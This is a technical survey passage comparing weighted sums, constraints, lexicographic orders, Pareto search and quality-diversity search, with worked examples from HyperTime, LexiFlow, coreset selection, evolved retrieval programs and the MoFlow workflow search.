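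Chen's result for the headline score agrees with *FML-bench* (2026), which compares search strategies for agents that do machine-learning research. In that comparison, Autoresearch's simple rule did as well overall as a tree search that keeps several branches open. The simple rule tended to do better than broader searches when improvements were easy to find, and worse when improvements were rare.

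Mixing language models is another way to make a search more diverse. Donaghy and Rastogi (2026), in *DEI*, evolved programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to disable each other inside a simulated computer. Four different models working together filled 81% of the grid, compared with 59% for four copies of the same model and 63% for a single model with the same total number of calls. The researchers also measured the share of human-written programs that each champion beat or tied, a score that was not used to fill the grid. For all four models, this share was highest in the mixed group. With Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, it was 70%, compared with 54% among copies of itself and 65% alone.

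These figures are somewhat too high because they are the best results from any round, and they come from only a few runs. The search also rewarded surviving against evolved programs, which is very close to winning against human-written ones. The mixed group's advantage is therefore evidence that diversity helps a program do well against new opponents, but it provides little evidence about a property such as latency that can conflict with the score.

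## Settings tuned in order of priority for data that change over time

Quality-diversity search keeps many candidates, so people can decide afterwards how much accuracy to give up for speed. If people rank the objectives beforehand, a search can instead return a single candidate. *HyperTime* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tunes hyperparameters this way for models that must work on data from later years. It puts average performance on past data first and performance in the worst past period second.

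The first experiment used models trained with random hyperparameters on Electricity, a dataset that covers two and a half years. Models with a lower loss on earlier data generally had a lower loss on later data too, much as Miller and colleagues found for other natural shifts. However, some of the models with the lowest earlier losses performed equally well on the earlier data but very differently on the later data. Choosing among these models by another measure would reduce average performance only slightly and might find one that performs better as the data change.

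### Why the worst period might matter

HyperTime divides past data into consecutive time periods. For each configuration (a full set of hyperparameter values), it trains a model on all periods but one, measures the loss on the period left out, and repeats this for every period. When training takes a lot of computation, it trains only one model per configuration and tests it on data from the end of each period. Among the configurations whose average loss is within 1% of the lowest, HyperTime selects the one with the lowest loss in its worst period.

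A model that failed in one past period may fail again if similar conditions return. Zhang and colleagues turn this into a theorem by assuming that the future will resemble one of the past periods, though nobody knows which. If the configuration that does best in that period has an average loss within the tolerance, HyperTime compares it with the others on worst-period loss, and so chooses a configuration whose worst-period loss is no higher. Choosing on average loss alone gives much weaker protection. With six periods, an average loss of 0.15 can mean a loss of 0.9 in one period and zero in the rest.

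The theorem guarantees less than it may seem to. If the ideal configuration has a loss of 0.10 in the period that matters and 0.30 in its worst period, the guaranteed bound on loss is only about 0.30. Nobody can check whether a 1% tolerance is wide enough to include that configuration. The theorem's allowance for sampling error also assumes a configuration fixed in advance, but HyperTime chooses one using the same data it measures losses on. The measured losses of the chosen configuration therefore tend to be too low, a bias that also affects the winning scores in hotel search.

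### Three configurations and a tolerance

Suppose a search has found three configurations:

| Configuration | Average loss | Worst-period loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| B | 0.104 | 0.150 |
| C | 0.108 | 0.120 |

With zero tolerance, A wins, because worst-period losses would matter only if two averages were exactly equal, which is as rare here as it was under the coding agents' rule for breaking ties. With a tolerance of 5%, any average up to 0.105 counts as equal to the best, and B wins because its worst-period loss is lower than A's. With a tolerance of 10%, C wins, although its average loss is 8% higher than A's.

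Suppose the search applies the tolerance by comparing configurations in pairs and treating two average losses as tied if they are within 5% of each other. B then beats A and C beats B, both on worst-period loss. But C's average loss is more than 5% above A's, so A beats C. A search that always moves to the winner of the latest pair could repeat this cycle forever. With a longer chain of configurations, it could also accept a 4% higher average loss at every step and end far outside the tolerance.

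Measuring every configuration against the best average found so far prevents this. That average is 0.100, so the limit is 0.105 for all three. Only A and B meet it, and the search selects B regardless of the order in which it compares them.

### How LexiFlow searches

HyperTime searches with LexiFlow, a method Zhang, Jia and colleagues presented in *Targeted Hyperparameter Optimization with Lexicographic Preferences Over Multiple Objectives* (2023). Microsoft's tuning library, FLAML, also includes LexiFlow. An example in the library's guide, *Tune User Defined Function*, puts validation loss first and prediction time second, with a tolerance of 0.02 on the loss.

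LexiFlow treats a configuration as a point in a space with one coordinate per hyperparameter. From the current point *c*, it draws a random direction *u* and tests *c* + δ*u*, where δ is the step size. If that point is no better, it tests *c* − δ*u*, and if neither is better, it stays at *c*. The method requires only a rule for deciding which of two configurations is better, not a single number for each one's overall quality.

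To apply the rule, LexiFlow first works out the limit on average loss,

$$z=(1+\kappa)\times\text{lowest average loss found so far},$$

where κ is the tolerance. If both configurations meet the limit, the one with the lower worst-period loss wins. Otherwise, the one with the lower average loss wins.

The limit tightens as the search finds better averages. Suppose the search is at B and tests D, which has an average loss of 0.098 and a worst-period loss of 0.210. The limit falls to 0.1029, so B no longer meets it and the search moves to D. A still meets the limit and has a better worst period than D, but LexiFlow compares only new points with the current one and the best so far, so it doesn't return to A unless it tests A again. A team can recover A by applying the final limit to the full log of results.

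The pseudocode in the HyperTime paper has a related problem. It sets a target for each objective from the configurations accepted so far, leaving out the one being tested. If the search is at A and tests B, both meet both targets, so the search chooses the one with the lower average and stays at A. The paper's text instead describes targets based on all the configurations tested, including B, and with those targets the search moves to B as intended.

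With *d* hyperparameters, LexiFlow reduces its step size, δ, after 2^(*d*−1) failed steps. It multiplies δ by the square root of (*t*′ + 1)/(*t* + 1), where *t* is the current step and *t*′ is the last successful one. If the last success was at step 49 and the current step is 199, δ is halved. Once δ falls below a minimum, the search restarts from a random point near its original starting point, with a larger initial step, in case it was stuck in a poor region. For the ten hyperparameters that Zhang and colleagues tuned in one type of model, the first reduction comes after 512 failed steps, each of which tests two configurations. A search limited to a few hundred configurations would therefore never reduce its step size.

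### HyperTime's results

Zhang and colleagues tuned models built from many small decision trees on three datasets: one for estimating ships' power use, one of simulated city temperatures over 75 years, and Electricity. They compared HyperTime with default hyperparameters and with three methods that search for the lowest average loss. CFO, much like LexiFlow, searches in random directions. Bayesian optimization predicts which configurations are worth testing, and Hyperband tests many with little compute and continues with the best. The table shows the average loss over the test periods, then the loss in the worst period, averaged over five runs.

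| Method | Ship power | Temperature | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1,240; 1,936 | 1.153; 1.283 | 0.170; 0.219 |
| CFO | 1,476; 2,404 | 1.093; 1.205 | 0.178; 0.227 |
| Bayesian optimization | 1,967; 2,929 | 1.071; 1.160 | 0.174; 0.217 |
| Hyperband | 1,757; 2,923 | 1.091; 1.194 | 0.178; 0.232 |
| HyperTime | 1,109; 1,397 | 1.064; 1.149 | 0.165; 0.211 |

On two of the three datasets, all three searches that optimized average loss did worse on later data than no tuning. HyperTime did best on every measure, but its lead was clearly larger than the variation between runs only on the ship data. On Electricity, the standard deviation between runs was about 0.04, several times the differences between methods.

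The comparison also changes two things at once. HyperTime uses periods in order of date, whereas CFO used the ordinary method of shuffling the data before dividing it. Zhang and colleagues ran both searches with both kinds of division:

| Search and division of the data | Ship power, average | Ship power, worst | Electricity, average | Electricity, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFO, shuffled | 1,476 | 2,404 | 0.1781 | 0.2274 |
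| HyperTime, shuffled | 1,443 | 2,241 | 0.1825 | 0.2286 |
| CFO, by date | 1,169 | 1,669 | 0.1689 | 0.2106 |
| HyperTime, by date | 1,109 | 1,397 | 0.1653 | 0.2112 |

Most of the improvement came from dividing the data by date, which accounted for 73% of the reduction in worst-period loss on the ship data and all of it on Electricity. Adding the priority order reduced worst-period loss by a further 16% on the ship data but didn't reduce it on Electricity. When the data were shuffled, the priority order had little effect on the ship data and made results on Electricity slightly worse, probably because shuffled parts are so similar that chance mostly determines which one is worst.

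When the data were divided by date, tuning in order of priority also lowered the average loss on later data in these runs, by 5% for the ships and 2% for Electricity, even though it accepted up to 1% more average loss during the search. The lowest loss found in a search is partly luck, so accepting a slightly higher one may not worsen results on new data.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, HyperTime beat a search on worst-period loss alone and a search that put worst-period loss first and average loss second. It also beat a weighted sum with 0.99 on average loss and 0.01 on worst-period loss, which they chose to match the 1% tolerance. But this weighted sum accepts a rise of 0.001 in average loss only if worst-period loss falls by at least 0.099, while on Electricity a 1% tolerance allows that rise for any fall. HyperTime also beat weighted sums with up to 0.2 on worst-period loss, which is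 better evidence for its order of priority. Zhang and colleagues did not compare HyperTime with a search for the Pareto front or with a fixed limit on worst-period loss.

Another experiment trained neural networks on American high school yearbook photographs from before 1970 and tested them on photographs from later years. HyperTime reached 84.6% accuracy on average and 73.9% in the worst period, compared with 83.9% and 73.1% for CFO. An untuned network reached 77.7% and 65.2%, so tuning with either method accounted for most of the gain. The order of priority mattered more with LISA, a training method meant to withstand changes over time. With LISA, CFO's worst-period accuracy fell to 65.8%, while HyperTime's fell only to 71.9%. On all six datasets of a benchmark for changes over time, HyperTime beat an untuned network both on average and in the worst period, but that comparison doesn't separate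 the effect of the order from the effect of tuning.

### Accuracy first, data size second

The same method can reduce the amount of training data. A coreset is a subset of the data chosen so that a model trained on it performs nearly as well as one trained on all of it. *Refined Coreset Selection* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) puts performance first, then reduces the number of examples. Its search trains a network on a subset, measures the network's loss on the full data, and uses LexiFlow to decide which examples to add or remove.

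An equally weighted sum of the loss and the subset size failed because the two have very different scales. Suppose the loss is around 2 and the subset has 200 examples. Removing two examples then offsets a rise of 2 in the loss, so the search keeps removing examples and the network learns little. A different weight could correct this, but Xia and colleagues point out that the right weight depends on the data, the network and the training method.

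They tested three tolerances on 1,000 handwritten digits, with 20 runs for each result:

| Tolerance | Loss, starting from 200 examples | Final size | Loss, starting from 400 examples | Final size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.92 | 191 | 1.05 | 384 |
| 30% | 2.26 | 185 | 1.29 | 373 |
| 40% | 2.48 | 176 | 1.82 | 366 |

When the search started from 400 examples, raising the tolerance from 20% to 40% reduced the size by 5% and raised the loss by 73%. The loss can rise by more than the tolerance because LexiFlow measures the tolerance relative to the best loss found in the same run. With a wide tolerance, the search spends more time removing examples and less time looking for a low loss, so the best loss it finds is higher.

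On three larger sets of small images, the method had the highest test accuracy in 10 of 12 comparisons with seven existing methods, by 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points, and used 2% to 10% fewer examples. These savings are modest for a method that aims at the smallest possible coreset, and they depend heavily on the starting size. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, a search that started from 4,000 examples ended with 3,745 and an accuracy of 84.5%, while one that started from 3,000 ended with 2,832 and an accuracy of 84.0%. Starting from the smaller set therefore saved far more examples than the search did, with a loss of half a percentage point of accuracy. Running the search for four times as many steps removed only another 1% to 2% of the examples.

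Xia and colleagues prove that their search will eventually reach the smallest size within the tolerance if each step has at least some fixed chance of making real progress. The proof does not cover how long this takes.

### What the order costs in theory

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that brings the most reward. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) gives algorithms that maximize one reward first and a second only among the policies that are best on the first. In one version, the program finds how much of the main reward it can get, then maximizes the other reward while keeping the main one within a small tolerance of that level. This is constrained optimization in which the search sets the limit, so a team that puts safety first doesn't need to know beforehand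 how much safety is achievable. However, the algorithms aim for a safe final policy and don't guarantee safety during learning.

Small tolerances can add up when a program makes many decisions in a row. In another version, the program treats two actions as tied if their expected total rewards differ by at most τ. Skalse and colleagues prove that the final policy's loss of main reward is at most

$$\frac{\tau}{1-\gamma},$$

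where γ is the weight on each step's reward relative to the step before. With γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.01 per decision allows a total loss of 1, a hundred times as much. To be sure of the exact optimum, the tolerance must be smaller than the smallest difference between any two actions' expected rewards, which people usually cannot know in advance.

Objectives lower in the order can also take more trials to optimize. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain payoffs, and its regret is the total payoff it loses by not always choosing the best one. Xue, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Lexicographic Lipschitz Bandits*, give an algorithm whose regret on the *i*-th objective after *T* choices grows at most in proportion to

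$$(1+\lambda+\cdots+\lambda^{i-1})\;T^{(d+1)/(d+2)},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here λ is an upper limit on how strongly the objectives trade off against each other, and *d* depends on how many options are nearly optimal for the objective in question. The first factor is 1 for the top objective. If λ is 2, it is 3 for the next objective and 7 for the one after that.

If *d* is 1 for all of them, average regret per choice falls with the cube root of the number of choices. Lowering the second objective's bound to the level of the first then takes 3³, or 27, times as many choices, and lowering the third's takes 7³, or 343, times as many. This is a worst-case bound, so an actual search may need far fewer. It is still a reason to rank only two or three objectives. Another reason is that the guarantee of Skalse and colleagues for an arbitrary tolerance covers only the two most important rewards.

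### Whether people have such an order

Few people hold priorities in a strict order, where no improvement in the worst period, however large, could justify the slightest rise in average loss. Tolerating a small rise in average loss softens this rule but creates an abrupt cutoff. With a 1% tolerance, the search would accept a 0.9% rise for a trivial improvement in the worst period but reject a 1.1% rise that cut worst-period loss in half. A weighted sum would treat those two cases more sensibly.

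The result also depends on how the objective is measured. A relative tolerance of 1% on accuracy lets a 99% accurate model fall to 98.01%, which nearly doubles its errors, while the same tolerance on the error rate allows a rise only from 1% to 1.01%. FLAML also accepts absolute tolerances, but a tolerance of 0.02 is 20% of a loss of 0.10 and only 2% of a loss of 1.

Noise makes the right tolerance harder to choose, because the cutoff depends on the best score found. In the earlier example of 50 equally good hotel-search programs, the winner's nDCG@10 was about 0.009 too high. A tolerance of 1% of a score of 0.42 would then admit only about six of the 50 and exclude the other 44, which are equally good, before the secondary objective is considered.

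Xia and colleagues reply that an order is easier to specify because people don't have to weight objectives on different scales, and that it fits decisions where one objective clearly matters more. People still have to choose a tolerance, which affects the result as much as a weight would, but they can state it in the units of one objective. In Microsoft's example, a team has to decide how much extra loss it would accept for a faster model, but not how much loss each millisecond is worth.

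## The protections compared on the same candidates

This small experiment applies each kind of protection to the same five retrieval programs from RankEvolve and compares which program each one selects. The original BM25 program takes 57 ms per query, and the evolved programs take 58.5, 111, 172 and 649 ms. Each rule in the table chooses a program by score on the selection data, and the last column shows how that program did on held-out data.

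| Rule | Program chosen | Selection score | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 649 ms | 44.58 | 52.22 |
| At most 200 ms | 172 ms | 44.35 | 51.20 |
| At most 100 ms | 58.5 ms | 42.87 | 50.47 |
| Score first, tolerance 0.25 points | 172 ms | 44.35 | 51.20 |
| Score first, tolerance 1.5 points | 111 ms | 43.31 | 51.33 |
| Score first, tolerance 2 points | 58.5 ms | 42.87 | 50.47 |
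| Grid: below 100, 100 to 200, above 200 ms | 58.5, 172 and 649 ms | 42.87, 44.35, 44.58 | 50.47, 51.20, 52.22 |

Selecting on the headline score alone adds 477 ms of delay, for a total of 649 ms, to gain the last 0.23 points. The 200 ms limit rules out this choice because the latency is too high, and the 0.25-point tolerance rules it out because the gain is too small to count.

The usual advice on tolerances can lead to any of the five programs, depending on how the scores are scaled. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (Doyle-Finch and Freitas, 2025) gives a typical range of 0.01 to 0.05 for objectives that run from 0 to 1. If 1 stands for a perfect score of 100, that range is 1 to 5 points, and the choice moves from the 172 ms program to the original as the tolerance grows. If 0 and 1 stand for the worst and best scores among the five programs,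 the range is 0.04 to 0.21 points, and the 649 ms program always wins.

### What a point of score is worth

A weighted sum needs a price: how many milliseconds of delay a team would accept for one more point.

| Delay accepted per point | Choice by selection score | Choice by held-out score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 58.5 ms | original |
| 50 ms | 58.5 ms | 58.5 ms |
| 100 ms | 172 ms | 111 ms |
| 500 ms | 172 ms | 111 ms |
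| 1,000 ms | 172 ms | 649 ms |
| 3,000 ms | 649 ms | 649 ms |

On the selection data, the 172 ms program is the best choice at any exchange rate between 76 and 2,075 ms per point, so a team could misjudge its rate by a factor of ten and still choose the same program. The 111 ms program is not the best choice at any rate, because it scores 43.31 points and the straight line between its two neighbors on the Pareto front passes through 43.56 at 111 ms. On held-out data, the 111 ms program is the best choice at any rate between 62 and 604 ms per point.

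A different formula can reach it. ParEGO, a search method that Theodorakopoulos, Wever and Lindauer (2026) extend in *Dynamic Hyperparameter Importance for Efficient Multi-Objective Optimization*, minimizes

$$\max_j\,(w_j f_j)+0.05\sum_j w_j f_j,$$

where $f_j$ is the loss on objective *j* and $w_j$ its weight. The first term depends only on the worst weighted loss. Suppose we scale lost score and query time so that the best of the five programs has 0 and the worst has 1, then give them weights of 0.3 and 0.7. The 111 ms program gets 0.097, compared with 0.126 for the 58.5 ms program and 0.143 for the 172 ms one, and so it wins.

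### The same choices on held-out data

The 111 ms program is faster than the 172 ms program and scores 0.13 points higher on held-out data. That difference may be due to chance, but even if the two programs are equally good, the faster one is the better choice. The 200 ms limit, the smallest tolerance, the middle cell of the grid and a wide range of weights all selected the 172 ms program, and none of these rules corrects errors in the scores it uses.

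The loss in score allowed by a tolerance can also change on new data. With a tolerance of 0.25, the chosen program lost 0.23 points on the selection data and 1.02 on the held-out data. With a tolerance of 1.5, it lost 1.27 points on the selection data and 0.89 on the held-out data. Query time should carry over better because it depends less on which queries are in the sample. The published times can't confirm this because they average over all 28 datasets.

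One remedy is to keep the whole Pareto front and rescore it on held-out data before choosing. All five programs are on the front by their selection scores, but the 172 ms program drops off the front when rescored. The team then needs a third set of data to measure the final choice, because it has used the second for selection.

The rules also leave out indexing time, the time needed to prepare each document for searching. Nian and colleagues report 1.79 ms per document for the original and 2.81 ms for the slowest program, an increase they call negligible. At those rates, the 8.84 million passages in Vespa's test would take 6.9 hours to index instead of 4.4. Adding a 2 ms limit on indexing each document, alongside the 200 ms limit on queries, changes the choice from the 172 ms program to the 111 ms one, which indexes a document in 1.77 ms.

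This comparison chooses among finished programs, but a rule applied from the start would have changed which programs the search produced. With a 200 ms limit, the search might have spent its last 116 steps improving fast programs and found one that scores above 44.35. It might also have discarded slow programs whose descendants would have been fast, which is why Mouret and Clune search all cells together.

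The effect of adding a latency axis to RankEvolve's grid is hard to predict. According to *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026), OpenEvolve, the software RankEvolve runs on, uses its grid to supply extra example programs to the language model and chooses the parent program by other rules. Nian and colleagues write that the grid also determines which new programs are accepted. If so, a latency axis would at least have kept more fast programs available.

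### Where the rules coincide

A lexicographic order is a constraint whose limit depends on the best score found, as in the reinforcement-learning algorithms of Skalse and colleagues. For the retrieval programs, "score first, tolerance 0.25" means

$$\text{minimize query time subject to score}\ \ge\ 44.58-0.25 .$$

Once the list of candidates is finished, the order and a latency limit can always be set to pick the same program. Here, any tolerance from 0.23 up to 1.27 points picks the same program as any latency limit from 172 up to 649 ms.

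The 200 ms limit and the quality-first order would choose different programs if the search found one that scores 46 and takes two seconds. The limit would still pick the 172 ms program. The order, with its tolerance of 0.25, would require at least 45.75 points, which only the two-second program reaches. Putting quality first therefore protects speed only against quality gains smaller than the tolerance. A team that wants to protect speed with an order has to put speed first. With a tolerance of 50 ms above the fastest program, programs can take up to 107 ms, and the 58.5 ms program wins.

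Schneider and colleagues point out that quality-diversity search amounts to a set of constrained searches, with the cell boundaries as the limits. The winner of the cell below 100 ms is the program that a 100 ms limit picks. The winner of the cell between 100 and 200 ms is the program that a 200 ms limit picks only if no program below 100 ms scores higher. Overlapping cells, like those for the device sizes, avoid this problem.

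A weighted sum can match any limit if the trade-off front has no dents, and randomly mixing programs removes dents. This is why a single multiplier could reproduce the fair lottery over job applicants. If the search engine sends 47% of queries to the 172 ms program and the rest to the 58.5 ms one, the mixture averages 111 ms per query and scores 43.56 points on the selection data. That beats the 111 ms program on the selection data, but the mixture's 50.81 points on held-out data would not. However, a mixture can only meet a limit on average query time, and almost half of the queries would still take 172 ms.

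Repeating a constrained search with different limits can trace out a front. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) uses a version of this that needs little compute as a comparison method. The method trains one classifier without constraints, then varies the target true positive rate that all groups must share and calculates each group's cut-off for each target. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) favors the multi-objective view because it includes partly fair solutions. A constraint that allows a gap above zero can also include them, but it takes a set of limits to show how much performance is lost at each level of fairness.

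### What each method asks for

| Method | Needed in advance | Result | Cost in evaluations | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | A weight for each objective | One candidate | A new search for each set of weights | Misses candidates in dents; a large gain can pay for any loss |
| Constraint | A limit for each protected property | One candidate | A new search for each set of limits | Finds nothing if the limit is too tight; uses up the slack if it is loose |
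| Lexicographic order | An order and tolerances | One candidate | A new search for each order or tolerance | A large gain on the first objective overrides all the others |
| Pareto search | Objectives that can be measured | A front | One search, usually larger | With many or noisy objectives, keeps too many candidates |
| Quality-diversity search | Measurable axes and cell boundaries | The best candidate in each cell | One search, divided among the cells | Leaves cells empty; ignores properties without an axis |

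If a team logs every candidate it tries, it can sometimes apply a different selection rule afterwards instead of running a new search. But the log will contain few good candidates for a rule the search wasn't optimizing for.

Karl and colleagues suggest choosing between a limit and an objective by asking whether further improvement has any value. A model that must fit in a device's memory needs a limit, since saving more memory may bring no benefit. If every megabyte saved is useful, memory should be an objective.

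### Direct comparisons

Few studies compare these methods on the same task, and none seems to include constrained, multi-objective, lexicographic and quality-diversity search together. The largest recent comparison, *MoFlow* (Lu, Lozano and colleagues, 2026), compares one multi-objective search with many weighted sums. It searches for agentic workflows, which combine several language-model calls with steps such as running code or voting among answers. *MoFlow* scores each workflow on accuracy, tokens used, the number of calls that must run one after another, consistency between repeated runs, and robustness to rewording of the question.

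In each trial, MoFlow draws random weights for the five objectives and builds a workflow one edit at a time, choosing edits that suit those weights. It then runs the workflow and records all five results separately. For every partial workflow in the search tree, MoFlow stores the Pareto front of the results from its completions. A user can later supply any weights, and MoFlow looks up a suitable workflow without searching again.

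The six rival methods were built to maximize one score, so Lu and colleagues gave each of them a weighted sum of the five objectives. They ran each of the six eleven times, with a different set of weights each time, and ran MoFlow once without those weights. They then measured the hypervolume of each method's eleven workflows on held-out questions.

| Method | Competition math (AIME) | Hard math (MATH) | Short programs (MBPP) | Software repair (SWE-Bench) | Science (GPQA) | Multi-step questions (HotpotQA) | Mean |
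|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFlow | 29.85 | 21.87 | 27.71 | 7.11 | 17.41 | 18.57 | 20.42 |
| EvoMAS | 28.68 | 20.74 | 22.59 | 7.30 | 20.14 | 30.35 | 21.63 |
| ADAS | 27.71 | 19.84 | 26.50 | 6.84 | 20.17 | 28.89 | 21.66 |
| MoFlow, online | 31.39 | 21.69 | 34.92 | 7.54 | 18.42 | 30.14 | 24.02 |
| MoFlow, offline | 33.02 | 21.85 | 35.14 | 6.89 | 20.39 | 29.27 | 24.43 |

MoFlow's online version runs the workflows it builds, and its offline version relies on a predictor trained on earlier runs. The online version's mean score is 10.9% above that of ADAS, the best rival, and the offline version's is 12.8% above. Lu and colleagues credit MoFlow with the best result on four of the six benchmarks by counting whichever version did better on each. Each version alone beats every rival on three. About 60% of the online version's lead over ADAS comes from MBPP, and without that benchmark the lead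 would be 5.5%. The paper lists a single random seed, so the smaller differences could be chance.

The single online search also used many tokens, 116 to 597 million, compared with roughly 62 to 316 million for all eleven runs of a rival. On the AIME problems, MoFlow used 132 million tokens and rivals averaged 5.6 to 28.7 million per set of weights, so MoFlow would save tokens only for a team that needed at least 5 to 24 sets, depending on the rival. The offline version used about 3 million tokens per search, but its predictor learned from six online searches that had used 1.3 billion in total.

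The consistency and robustness measures are both 1 minus four times the variance in accuracy, so a workflow that gets every answer wrong every time has a perfect score on both. Such a workflow adds nothing to hypervolume because its accuracy is zero. But Lu and colleagues also compare the best value each method reached on each objective separately, and there its perfect scores can count. MoFlow's lookup also uses a weighted sum, so it would not select a workflow in a dent even if the search had stored it.

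The rivals differ from MoFlow in much more than how they treat objectives, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the front itself contributed. Doyle-Finch and Freitas ran a better-controlled comparison between a lexicographic order and Pareto selection. They searched for counterfactuals, changes to a person's data that would reverse a model's decision, such as a higher salary that would get a loan approved. A counterfactual should be valid (actually reverse the decision), stay close to the original data, change few features and be plausible. Doyle-Finch and Freitas took an existing evolutionary algorithm and replaced its Pareto selection with an order that puts validity first. They kept the other operators, the population size and the number of generations unchanged.

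About 94% of the results from the lexicographic search were valid across five datasets and three kinds of model, compared with about 45% from the Pareto search. The two searches performed about equally well on the other three objectives. The settings had been tuned for the Pareto search, which makes the lexicographic search's advantage in validity more convincing. But the lexicographic search returns one counterfactual per run, while the Pareto search returns a whole front. A user can run each member of the front through the model and discard the invalid ones, so whether a good valid one remains matters more than the 45% rate.

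Validity is also a yes-or-no requirement, so a constraint suits it better than an order with a tolerance. The model approves a loan at a probability of 0.5, and the tolerance was 0.01. So in the basic version of the search, an application with a probability of 0.495 ties with a valid one and can win by being closer to the original data. This may explain some of the 6% of results that were invalid. Doyle-Finch and Freitas did not test a constraint.

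The best evidence for quality-diversity search still comes from the architecture searches by Schneider and colleagues. Their niche searches usually reached a given result sooner than the matching multi-objective searches. They repeated the comparison on a larger space of phone-sized networks, running each search 100 times with 100 evaluations per run. The niche search did better on every problem, including those with limits on both latency and size. For one phone, their joint search also found networks with slightly lower error than separate constrained searches did at six of the seven latency limits, and slightly higher error at the strictest.

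Researchers test most new methods only against others of the same kind. Theodorakopoulos and colleagues compare their version of ParEGO with five other multi-objective methods and report a front 62% better than standard ParEGO's on tuning tasks. That result doesn't help a team decide whether it needs a front at all. Researchers sometimes leave out other kinds of method on purpose. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) excludes weighted sums as an unfair comparison because they require too much of the user, though it acknowledges that they can perform very well if someone knows the right weights. Weights are hard to choose, which is a good reason to prefer another method, but the researchers could still have tested a range of them, as Lu and colleagues did.

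*Efficient Online Lexicographic Generalized Low-Rank Matrix Bandits* (2026) compares theoretical limits on regret in bandit problems for a lexicographic method and a weighted sum. When the objectives don't trade off against each other, the limit grows with the square root of the number of objectives for the lexicographic method and in direct proportion to that number for the weighted sum. With nine objectives, the factors are 3 and 9. As the trade-off gets stronger, the weighted sum's limit grows, while the lexicographic method's limit for the top objective stays the same. These limits are worst-case guarantees, so the weighted sum may do just as well in practice.
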